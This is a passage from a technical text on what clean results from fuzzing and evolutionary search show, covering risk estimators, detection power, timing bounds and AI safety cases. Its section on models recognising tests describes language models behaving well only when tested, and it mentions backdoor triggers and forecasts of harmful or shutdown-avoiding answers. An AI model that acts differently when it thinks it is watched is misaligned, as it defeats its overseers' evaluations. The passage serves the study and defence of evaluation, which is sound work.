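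Both figures concern only the next input, so neither establishes whether a fault exists. Böhme imagines a client who wants the chance that an input exposes a vulnerability to be at most 10^−8. At OSS-Fuzz's 2017 rate of 10 trillion inputs a day, that would still allow 100,000 failing inputs a day. An attacker also chooses inputs differently from a fuzzer.

Böhme tested the estimates on six programs with AFL and found them fairly accurate, even though AFL's later inputs depend on earlier ones. But three years later, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for fuzzing without feedback substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer uses feedback. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

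They call the cause adaptive bias, meaning that the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search proceeds. Suppose there is a crash just after the RIFF check in the earlier example. At first, no one-byte change can reach it, but once the fuzzer has stored an input with the first three letters, each run has a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching it.

Suppose a fuzzer spends a million runs on paths it has already seen many times. One run then takes a new path past a check, into code where one run in ten finds another new path, and the next 20 runs find two more. Three paths have now appeared only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run finds a new path is about 0.000003, but the true chance is 0.1. The estimate still divides by the million earlier runs, although they give almost no information about the new code.

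Böhme and colleagues proposed estimators to correct for this bias. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested two of them on eight programs, running 20 campaigns of 24 hours on each. One counts only species that have appeared once since the fuzzer last stored a new input. Its estimate was about 100 times too low on the program where it did best, and far worse on most of the others. The formula they give still divides by the number of runs in the whole campaign, which may partly explain the error.

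The other estimator treats each stored input separately and combines the results according to how often the fuzzer picks each one. Its estimates were about 70 times too high on average, and on three of the programs they averaged above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

The average can exceed 1 because one run can reach many new pieces of code. In Lee and Böhme's example, the hundredth run enters a long, unexplored part of a program. The number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 1,021/100, or about 10. They propose counting the runs that contain such code instead. Three runs do, so the estimate is 3/100, or 0.03.

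Counting the runs that reached code no other run reached gives an estimate of how many runs would find something new if the fuzzer made the same number again. This estimate is much more accurate when the fuzzer uses no feedback. In one 24-hour campaign without feedback on FreeType, a library that draws fonts, 425 pieces of code were reached exactly once, but only 59 runs reached any of them. When the fuzzer made as many runs again as in the whole campaign, 58 of the new runs reached something new. With feedback, the estimate was still about 33 times too high on average.

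Lee and Böhme also compared the estimates with the actual chance of a new crash in four programs, again without feedback. Even the new method overestimated this chance by a factor of roughly 40 to 350. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, though it may keep a tester running a campaign long after it is worthwhile. But they chose programs in which fuzzing finds bugs within a day and counted only bugs that appeared during the experiment, so the comparison leaves out the rarer faults that most worry a tester who has found no failures.

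### A clean search as evidence

Instead of estimating a failure rate, a tester can ask how probable it is that the system has a failure at all. This requires the search's detection power and a prior, which is the probability of a failure before the search. If the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a failure after a clean search as

prior × (1 − power) / [prior × (1 − power) + (1 − prior)].

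Suppose 300 of 1,000 similar systems have a failure, so the prior is 0.3. A search with a detection power of 0.8 misses 60 of the 300. It also finds nothing in the 700 sound systems, so 760 systems get a clean result. Of those, 60, or about 8%, have a failure.

| Detection power | Failing systems missed (of 300) | Clean results (of 1,000) | Chance of a failure after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
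| 0 | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 210 | 910 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 760 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 703 | 0.4% |

A search that finds no failure is evidence of safety if its detection power is above zero, but with a power of 0.3 the evidence is quite weak. Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor for the view that no amount of fuzzing justifies any confidence that a program has no vulnerability. That seems right if nobody can estimate the detection power, but otherwise too pessimistic.

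The prior matters as much as the search. A tester who starts with a 60% chance of a failure and finds nothing in a search with a power of 0.8 ends at 23%, and so does a tester who starts at 30% and finds nothing in a search with a power of 0.3.

Repeating a search helps only if another run could find failures that the first one missed. A power of 0.8 might mean that each search has an 80% chance of finding any given failure, in which case a second clean search lowers the probability that the system has a failure from 8% to 1.7%. It might also mean that the search always finds the same 80% of failures and never finds the other 20%, perhaps because its representation can't encode them. In that case, the probability stays at 8% however many more clean searches are run.

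### Measuring detection power with seeded faults

One way to estimate detection power is fault seeding: putting known faults into copies of the system and counting how many the search finds. The test is fairest if each copy contains one fault, the search has its usual budget and oracle, and whoever sets up the search doesn't know what the faults are. Because the search is partly random, it should run several times on each copy.

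If the search finds 40 of 50 seeded faults, the estimated power is 0.8. With so few faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.89. If the prior probability of a failure is 0.3, the probability after a search that finds nothing could therefore be from about 5% to 12%, even if the seeded faults are typical of real ones.

Real faults from the past can also be used to estimate a search's power. In Gay's experiment, EvoSuite's tests detected seven of 16 real faults, which suggests a power of about 0.44. But people had already found those faults by other means, and they may be easier to find than the ones that remain.

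The main difficulty is that people can seed only the kinds of fault they know about. For the braking test, they might delay the brakes, weaken them, or shorten the range at which the car detects pedestrians. All of these reduce the smallest gap gradually, so the search should do well on them. Its success would not indicate how likely it is to find the fault in which glare blinds the camera at one exact sun direction.

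Suppose there is a 15% chance that the system has a fault of a known kind, a 15% chance that it has one of an unknown kind, and no chance that it has both. The search has a power of 0.9 for known kinds and 0.1 for unknown kinds. After a clean search, the chance of a known kind falls from 15% to about 2%, while the chance of an unknown kind rises slightly, from 15% to 16%. The total chance of a fault is then about 18%. A tester who assumed a power of 0.9 for all faults would have calculated 4%.

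Uesato and colleagues saw something similar with a simulated humanoid robot that had learned to stay standing. One of their methods restarted the robot from every position that had made it fall during training. One version of the robot never fell in this test because it had learned to handle those positions, but it still fell from others.

A high score is even less informative if the search started from the known failures, as in *DREAMTEST*, where the genetic algorithm mostly replayed them. People can also plant faults that a search will miss, such as the undetectable triggers that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

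The unexpected failures that evolutionary search has often found do not show that it would probably find one in a given system if one existed, because the record leaves out the failures that searches missed. A method that finds 1% of faults will still produce 100 surprises in systems that contain 10,000 faults between them.

A discovery that surprises people isn't necessarily hard for the search to make. GenProg's empty list, for example, was surprising but probably not hard to reach. A search could have a long record of such discoveries and almost no chance of finding a fault that its score doesn't reflect.

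### Estimating how often a system fails

A tester can still estimate the failure rate from a search that concentrates on dangerous cases if they know how strongly the search favours each case. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind did this in 2018 for the humanoid robot and a simulated car that had to avoid hitting walls.

They trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The final version of the humanoid typically fell only about once in 110,000 runs and had trained for fewer than 300,000, which gave the network far too few falls to learn from. So they trained the network on records from earlier, weaker versions, which fell more often. To search for a failure, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the humanoid from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

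In the median case, the method took 198 times fewer runs than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Because training the network took time, the overall speedup was smaller, at 27 times for the car and 61 times for the humanoid.

When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell in the random tests, so those tests could not rank these 36 against each other. With the guided method, they selected a version over three times more reliable than the one chosen using random tests.

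Importance sampling estimates a failure rate by running risky cases more often than they occur in use and giving each failure correspondingly less weight. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in glare, but a tester runs half of 1,000 tests in glare. Each failure in glare gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If there are ten such failures and no others, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.0002. An ordinary evolutionary search doesn't allow this correction because nobody knows how likely it was to produce each candidate.

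The guided method reduced the number of runs much less for estimating the failure rate than for finding a single failure. For the car, it needed 750 runs to have a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 runs and random testing needed 510,000. Estimating the rate accurately requires covering every important kind of failure, but a search for one failure can stop after finding the easiest.

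A bad prediction can still make the estimate too low. In the glare example, suppose the car also fails in one of every 1,000 encounters without glare. The 500 tests without glare would still have about a 61% chance of all passing, in which case the tester would report a rate of about 0.0002 when the true rate is about 0.0012. Uesato and colleagues note that their prediction method is insufficient if the final system's failures look nothing like those of the earlier versions. New kinds of failure are therefore a problem for this method as well as for seeded faults.

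### Forecasting rare answers from language models

Language models answer so many questions that even very rare failures matter, and a test set may be millions of times smaller than a day's use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use small tests to predict failures in large-scale use that had not yet appeared in those tests.

A model can respond differently each time it receives the same query, so researchers measured each query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. Of two queries that have never produced a harmful answer, one may have a one in a thousand chance of doing so and the other a one in a million chance. The probability therefore gives each query a graded score even when every observed answer is acceptable.

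They then looked at how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases. Their forecast takes the ten highest values in the test set, converts them to a scale on which they should lie close to a straight line, and extends that line. In terms of powers of ten, the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries is multiplied by ten. Here is an invented example in which it shrinks by a third each time:

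| Number of queries | Highest probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6, or 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10^−4, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60 |

A developer who measured only the first 1,000 queries would probably see no harmful answer, but could forecast that the worst query out of 100,000 would produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

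Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of over 3,000 on average.

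The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. That is an important advantage, because underestimates give developers false confidence.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this is quick to compute. A model can give the same instructions in many other words, so the true risk is higher than the measured risk. A smaller experiment used sampled full answers and a keyword search. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

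In another test, a model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many different instructions about its role. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was wrong by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no set of instructions in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one. The forecasts were therefore less accurate in cases where a developer's tests would have found no failure.

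Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was especially dangerous.

The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use. People who want harmful answers break this assumption by adapting their queries to the model. The experiments also covered increases of at most a factor of 1,000, so extending the line to billions of queries assumes that it stays straight.

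Jones and colleagues compare this with optimising queries to produce bad behaviour, which is what an evolutionary search does. They point out that an optimiser can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others because it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck. The two methods rely on different assumptions, so a developer has good reason to use both.

### When a model recognises the test

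All these methods assume that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. This assumption is reasonable for a braking system but less so for a language model. Researchers have reported that current language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they recognise a test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 ordinary conversations, but recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those. Its failure rate in tests is then 0.00005, and there is a 61% chance that 10,000 tests find nothing. The 3/n rule would then give an upper limit of 300 failures per million conversations, when the true number is 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the detection power is zero however many tests are run.

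A model may be especially likely to detect that it is being tested by an evolutionary search, because mutation and selection can produce strange queries that no ordinary user would send. If the model detects the test and behaves well as a result, the search finds nothing. Selection could instead favour natural-looking queries, if these bring the model closer to failing.

A search that finds seeded faults may still miss a model that misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is testing it. For example, developers might train copies of a model to give bad advice on certain topics and find that the search detects nearly all of them. If those copies misbehave whether or not they recognise a test, this detection rate gives no information about models that behave well only during tests. Choosing between models by their test results could even favour such models, much as Ofria's check favoured organisms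 that copied themselves slowly only during the test.

Tests that use queries from real conversations are harder for a model to recognise, though it may still notice other differences, such as tools that return invented results. Jones and colleagues also suggest using their forecasts to monitor a model after release, when the queries come from actual use. This greatly reduces the mismatch between tests and use, but people are already relying on the model by then.

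## Comparison with methods that bound the worst case, and use in safety approval

The estimates in the previous section all come from running the system. For some properties, engineers can instead analyse a program or a mathematical model and calculate a limit that no run can exceed.

### Lower and upper bounds

Suppose the controller for a car's brakes has to finish a calculation within 10 milliseconds. An evolutionary search for slow inputs finds one that takes 7 milliseconds. The true worst case is therefore at least 7 milliseconds, but it could be 7.1 or 25. To show that the controller never misses its deadline, an engineer needs an upper bound, which is a time that provably no input exceeds. Engineers call an analysis sound if its bound always has this property. The three quantities then stand in a fixed order:

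longest time found ≤ true worst case ≤ upper bound.

| Longest time found (ms) | Upper bound (ms) | Does the controller always meet the 10 ms deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | Yes |
| 7 | 14 | Unknown |
| 11 | 14 | No |

In the first row, the bound of 9 milliseconds makes the answer yes, with or without the search. The search also shows that the bound is at most 2 milliseconds too high. In the second row, more searching can settle the question only if it finds a run longer than 10 milliseconds, and more analysis can settle it only if it lowers the bound to 10 or less.

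In the worst case Hudson and colleagues found for their delivery system, the advisor doubled the distance. This is only a lower bound on the true worst case, since nobody calculated an upper bound.

### Timing a program

The two approaches can be compared most directly on program timing. Wegener and Mueller (2001), in *A comparison of static analysis and evolutionary testing*, tried both on several real-world programs. (This is Joachim Wegener, not Ingo Wegener, whose theorems appeared earlier.) Their evolutionary search runs the program and uses the measured running time as the score. Static analysis examines the possible paths through the code and simulates the processor to work out how long each could take, without running the program or needing any inputs.

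Wegener and Mueller concluded that the methods are complementary, because together they give upper and lower bounds on both the longest and the shortest time. The shortest time matters because a real-time program can also fail by responding too early. For the shortest time, the search gives the upper bound instead of the lower one.

For example, suppose a program takes 10 microseconds to start and then repeats a step ten times. The step usually takes 5 microseconds but sometimes takes 30. A simple static analysis must assume the step is slow every time, so its upper bound is 10 + 10 × 30 = 310 microseconds. If the data can trigger the slow version at most twice in a run, the true worst case is 10 + 2 × 30 + 8 × 5 = 110 microseconds. Suppose the search finds an input that triggers it only once. That run takes 10 + 30 + 9 × 5 = 85 microseconds.

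If the deadline is 200 microseconds, the program always meets it, but neither result shows this. The programmer can lower the bound to 110 microseconds by specifying that the slow version occurs at most twice. Real static analyses rely on this kind of information, especially about how many times a loop can repeat and which paths no input can take. So they need domain knowledge too, and a mistake in it is dangerous. If the programmer had specified "at most once", the analysis would have given an incorrect bound of 85 microseconds, exactly matching the search result.

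Joachim Wegener and colleagues also compared evolutionary search with other kinds of testing on six time-critical tasks in an engine control system. Evolutionary search did better than both random testing and the developers' own tests. Although the developers knew the code, their tests never found the longest running time and did worse than random testing on three tasks, probably because compilers and system calls affect timing in ways that even the developers could only guess. Evolutionary search suits this kind of problem because it needs only a score for each test.

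Doing better than random testing doesn't show that a search came close to the true maximum. *Structural performance measure of evolutionary testing applied to worst-case timing* (2000) notes that timing searches in general give only the time found, with no information on how far it is from the real extreme.

Even the lower bound holds only if the input can occur in use. Tracey and colleagues searched for inputs that would trigger run-time errors in an engine controller. They found a variety of errors, but these required situations that could not arise while the engine was operating. A slow input that required such a situation would overstate the worst case.

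### When the upper bound is too loose

An upper bound of 310 microseconds is correct but not much use to someone with a deadline of 200. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, in *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem*, consider upper bounds a necessary step in developing hard real-time systems, in which a missed deadline counts as a failure. They also explain why modern processors make the bounds hard to calculate. (Confusingly, engineers often call the bound itself the "worst-case execution time".)

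One difficulty is the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose a program reads from memory 1,000 times, and a read takes 1 nanosecond if the data is in the cache and 100 if it isn't. If 95% of the reads in a run are from the cache, reading takes about 6 microseconds in total. But if the analysis can't determine which reads those will be, it has to assume that none are, and allow 100 microseconds.

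Static estimates are sometimes about ten times as high as the times people observe in practice. The observed times are only lower bounds on the worst case, because the search may have missed slower runs, so the estimates may be too high by a smaller factor. An engineer can't tell from the gap alone how much of it is due to the analysis and how much to the search.

Loose bounds can also limit which processors designers can use. Mohan and Mueller (2008), in *Preserving Timing Anomalies in Pipelines of High-End Processors*, write that designers who need safe timing bounds have to avoid state-of-the-art processors, which are too complex to be predictable enough. A designer who needs a guarantee may therefore have to choose a slower processor.

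A further objection is that the guarantee applies only to a model of the processor. If the model allows 100 nanoseconds for a slow read and the real chip takes 120, the true worst case may exceed the bound. Evolutionary search is well suited to looking for this kind of mistake, because one measured run longer than the bound proves that the analysis is wrong somewhere. Looking for such a run is probably the most valuable thing a search can do for a proof, although failing to find one doesn't show that the model is right.

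### Clearing an aircraft's flight control laws

Before a new aircraft flies, its manufacturer must show that the flight control software, which turns the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces, keeps the aircraft stable. Engineers call this clearance. The software has to work at every permitted speed and altitude, even when the aircraft's mass, balance and aerodynamics differ somewhat from their expected values.

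The traditional method checks a fixed grid of speeds and altitudes. At each grid point, engineers calculate how much stability remains for each combination of the uncertain values' extremes. Ten uncertain values give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations per grid point. Adding the midpoint of each range raises the number to 3^10 = 59,049.

The worst case can lie between the grid points. Suppose the stability margin depends on the position x of the centre of gravity, which runs from 0 to 1, and equals

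2 + 40(x − 0.4)².

The margin is 8.4 at one extreme and 16.4 at the other, so checking only the extremes would pass an aircraft that needs a margin of 6. At x = 0.4 the margin is only 2. A search that can choose any value of x would find this quickly, because the margin falls steadily as x approaches 0.4.

In research on clearance, evolutionary optimisation found worse cases than the grid did. This is a strong reason to add such a search to the grid, but the search still gives no guarantee. Robustness analysis can give one by calculating a bound that covers every combination of values in a continuous range, including those between grid points. The calculation usually requires engineers to simplify the aircraft to a linear model, in which doubling a command doubles the response. Real control surfaces can move only so far and so fast, so the guarantee may not hold during a violent manoeuvre.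 Evolutionary search can use the full simulation, which includes those limits.

### When tools disagree about whether a violation exists

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test or verify control systems. In its falsification category, each tool looks for an input that makes a simulated system violate a stated requirement. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for eight tools and for random sampling. The organisers asked for ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations each, and replayed many of the reported violations on an independent checker.

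The table shows how many of the ten trials found a violation, for four of the requirements and some of the methods:

| Method | Car stays below speed 120 | Car stays below speed 50 at low engine speed | Cars keep their distance | Pacemaker keeps its rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| ATheNA | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| CRLFal | 10 | 10 | 8 | no result |
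| ForeSee | 8 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Part-X | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Each of these requirements has at least one input that violates it. Yet every method except CRLFal found no violation in any of its ten trials for at least one requirement, and CRLFal has no result for the pacemaker.

ForeSee is the closest of these to evolutionary search, because it uses an evolution strategy inside a larger procedure that chooses which part of the requirement to try to violate. It found violations of the first requirement in eight trials, while random sampling found none. On the pacemaker, random sampling found violations but ForeSee found none in ten trials, so a tester who ran only ForeSee could have wrongly concluded that the pacemaker always kept its rate.

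The first requirement is that the car's speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds. Random sampling found no violation in 15,000 simulations, so by the 3/n rule at most about 0.02% of inputs violate it. That limit may well be correct, but CRLFal, which trains an agent by trial and error, found a violation after only about 31 simulations on average. The throttle and brake can each change every five seconds, so a 20-second input has eight values. If a violation required all eight to fall in the most favourable 30% of their range, only about one random input in 15,000 would produce one.

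Another tool, GLLMPro, uses a language model to propose inputs, and its first simulation violated this requirement in every trial. The model receives the requirement and the names of the signals, which are presumably enough to suggest full throttle and no brake. ATheNA's developers had built the same idea into its score, which rewarded high throttle and low brake, but even with this domain knowledge ATheNA never found a violation.

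Part-X also estimates an upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the share of inputs that violate a requirement. Testers want this sort of figure after a search that finds no violations, but some of the limits are clearly wrong. For the requirement on the distance between cars, Part-X found no violation and put the limit at zero, although CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations in eight trials. Another requirement is that a car which shifts into second gear stays there for at least 2.5 seconds. Part-X again put the limit at zero, even though it had found a violation in all ten trials. Random sampling found one after 74 simulations on average, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs violate the requirement.

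Khandait and colleagues do not analyse these limits in depth. Part-X relies on a statistical model of the scores between tested points, so a poor fit could explain the error. Whatever the cause, a confidence limit of this kind is not a sound upper bound.

The replays also exposed problems with the reported violations. The tool FalCAuN reported that the cars failed to keep their distance in all ten trials of a version with freer inputs, but the checker did not confirm this. FalCAuN checks the signals only at separate moments and can miss what happens in between. On an engine model, the checker wrongly rejected some valid inputs because the exported file had rounded a throttle angle just below 61.2 degrees up to 61.2, which the rules don't allow.

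The table is not a fair ranking of search algorithms because CRLFal was limited to 100 simulations per trial and Part-X to 2,000. ATheNA's developers also reverse-engineered each model to write its scores, and the teams ran the tools on their own machines. Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner.

On one model, a steam condenser, no tool that reported a result found a violation. The requirement may hold for every permitted input, or the tools may all have missed a violation. The competition has a separate category for methods that could settle such a question. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) covers six tools that attempt reachability analysis on seven benchmark problems. Each tool calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach. If that region includes no forbidden state, the system is safe. Finding a forbidden state there is inconclusive, because the region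 may also contain states that the system never reaches.

### Search in safety approval

People who approve safety-critical systems usually combine searches with other evidence, as they did for ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Researchers stress-tested ACAS X in simulation by searching for the most likely sequences of events that end in a near collision. The search explored a tree of possible events rather than evolving a population, but as with evolutionary search, a clean result shows only that the search found no near collision in that simulator.

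Other researchers worked out mathematically when a piece of advice is safe, assuming simplified aircraft motion, and compared the results with the advice ACAS X gives. Such a proof covers every starting position, including those never simulated. But it does not cover pilots who respond more slowly than it assumes, whereas the stress test can include them.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that can arise even when every component works as designed, such as when glare blinds a camera. It distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from those that nobody has identified yet, and its aim is to reduce the remaining risk from both to an acceptable level.

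Evolutionary search can reveal unknown hazards, which engineers can then fix. A search that finds nothing does not reduce the number of unknown hazards. To argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, the manufacturer also needs evidence about how often hazardous scenarios occur in real traffic.

Developers of advanced AI have begun to discuss safety cases, which other industries have used for much longer. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They describe the debate about using safety cases for the most capable AI systems as being at an early stage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the systems don't pose unacceptable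 risk.

Neither definition requires proof that no failure exists, so a search that finds nothing can be part of the argument, but the definitions limit what it supports. A search for harmful answers from a chatbot provides little evidence about the same model in another context, such as running commands on a company's computers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* also counts fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development. If a developer does either after the search, the tested system is not quite the one in the safety case.

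The argument also has to connect the clean search to the claim of safety. Suppose a model has a harmful behaviour. The search has an 80% chance of reaching a prompt that triggers it, the model has a 70% chance of behaving in the test as it would in use, and the judge has a 90% chance of recognising the harmful answer. If these chances are independent, the detection power is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%. Reporting only the 80% figure in a safety case would make the clean result look much stronger than it is.

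Large language models have no practical equivalent of static timing analysis that could bound how harmful their answers get over all possible prompts. A company can sometimes bound the consequences instead. If it runs 50 AI agents and its payment system limits each one to spending 100 euros, the agents can't spend more than 5,000 euros between them, whatever prompts they receive. This bound depends on the payment system, which is much easier to analyse than the model. It covers only spending, so it doesn't limit the harm if an agent leaks a customer's address.

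### What a report of a clean search should contain

A reader can assess almost nothing from the statement "We searched and found no failures". The table lists the information the reader needs, with invented entries for the braking test.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Space searched | Crossing point 20 to 60 m ahead; walking speed 0.5 to 2.5 m/s; pedestrian steps out after 0 to 4 s |
| Fitness function | Smallest gap between car and pedestrian |
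| Oracle | A collision that prompt braking would have prevented |
| Budget | 2,000 simulator runs per search |
| Repetitions | 20 searches; smallest gap in each between 0.3 and 1.1 m |
| Random baseline | 6,000 random runs; no failures; smallest gap 0.8 m |
| Seeded faults | Search found 18 of 20 faults that delay or weaken the brakes; random testing found 16 |
| Not searched | Glare, wet roads, bends, pedestrians who stop or turn back, other simulators |

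Repeating the search was informative even though none of the searches found a failure. Some stopped at a gap of 1.1 metres while others reached 0.3 metres, so at least some stopped short of the minimum, and the true minimum may be below 0.3 metres. Readers couldn't see this if the report gave only the best search.

The random baseline shows whether the guided search got closer to failure than chance would. It also gives an upper limit on the failure rate, here about 0.05%, for scenarios drawn from the same distribution. The tester should state that distribution.

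Evaluations that use seeded faults also need a random baseline. Tracey tried two guided searches, one of them a genetic algorithm, on nuclear protection software containing about 170 seeded faults. Both found every fault, but random testing found over 90% of them, so fewer than 17 faults could show what the guidance added.

Other people should also be able to repeat the search. *ARCH-COMP25 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how participants in the previous year's competition submitted their tools with the necessary scripts and software, so that the organisers could run them all on the same hardware. A tester can provide the same materials, along with the random seeds.

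The list of what was not searched is the easiest item to leave out. It can never be complete, because nobody can list a hazard they haven't thought of, but the tester can write down everything the simulator held constant. In the braking test, that includes the car's speed, the number of pedestrians, the weather and the shape of the road, any of which could matter more than the three numbers the search varied.
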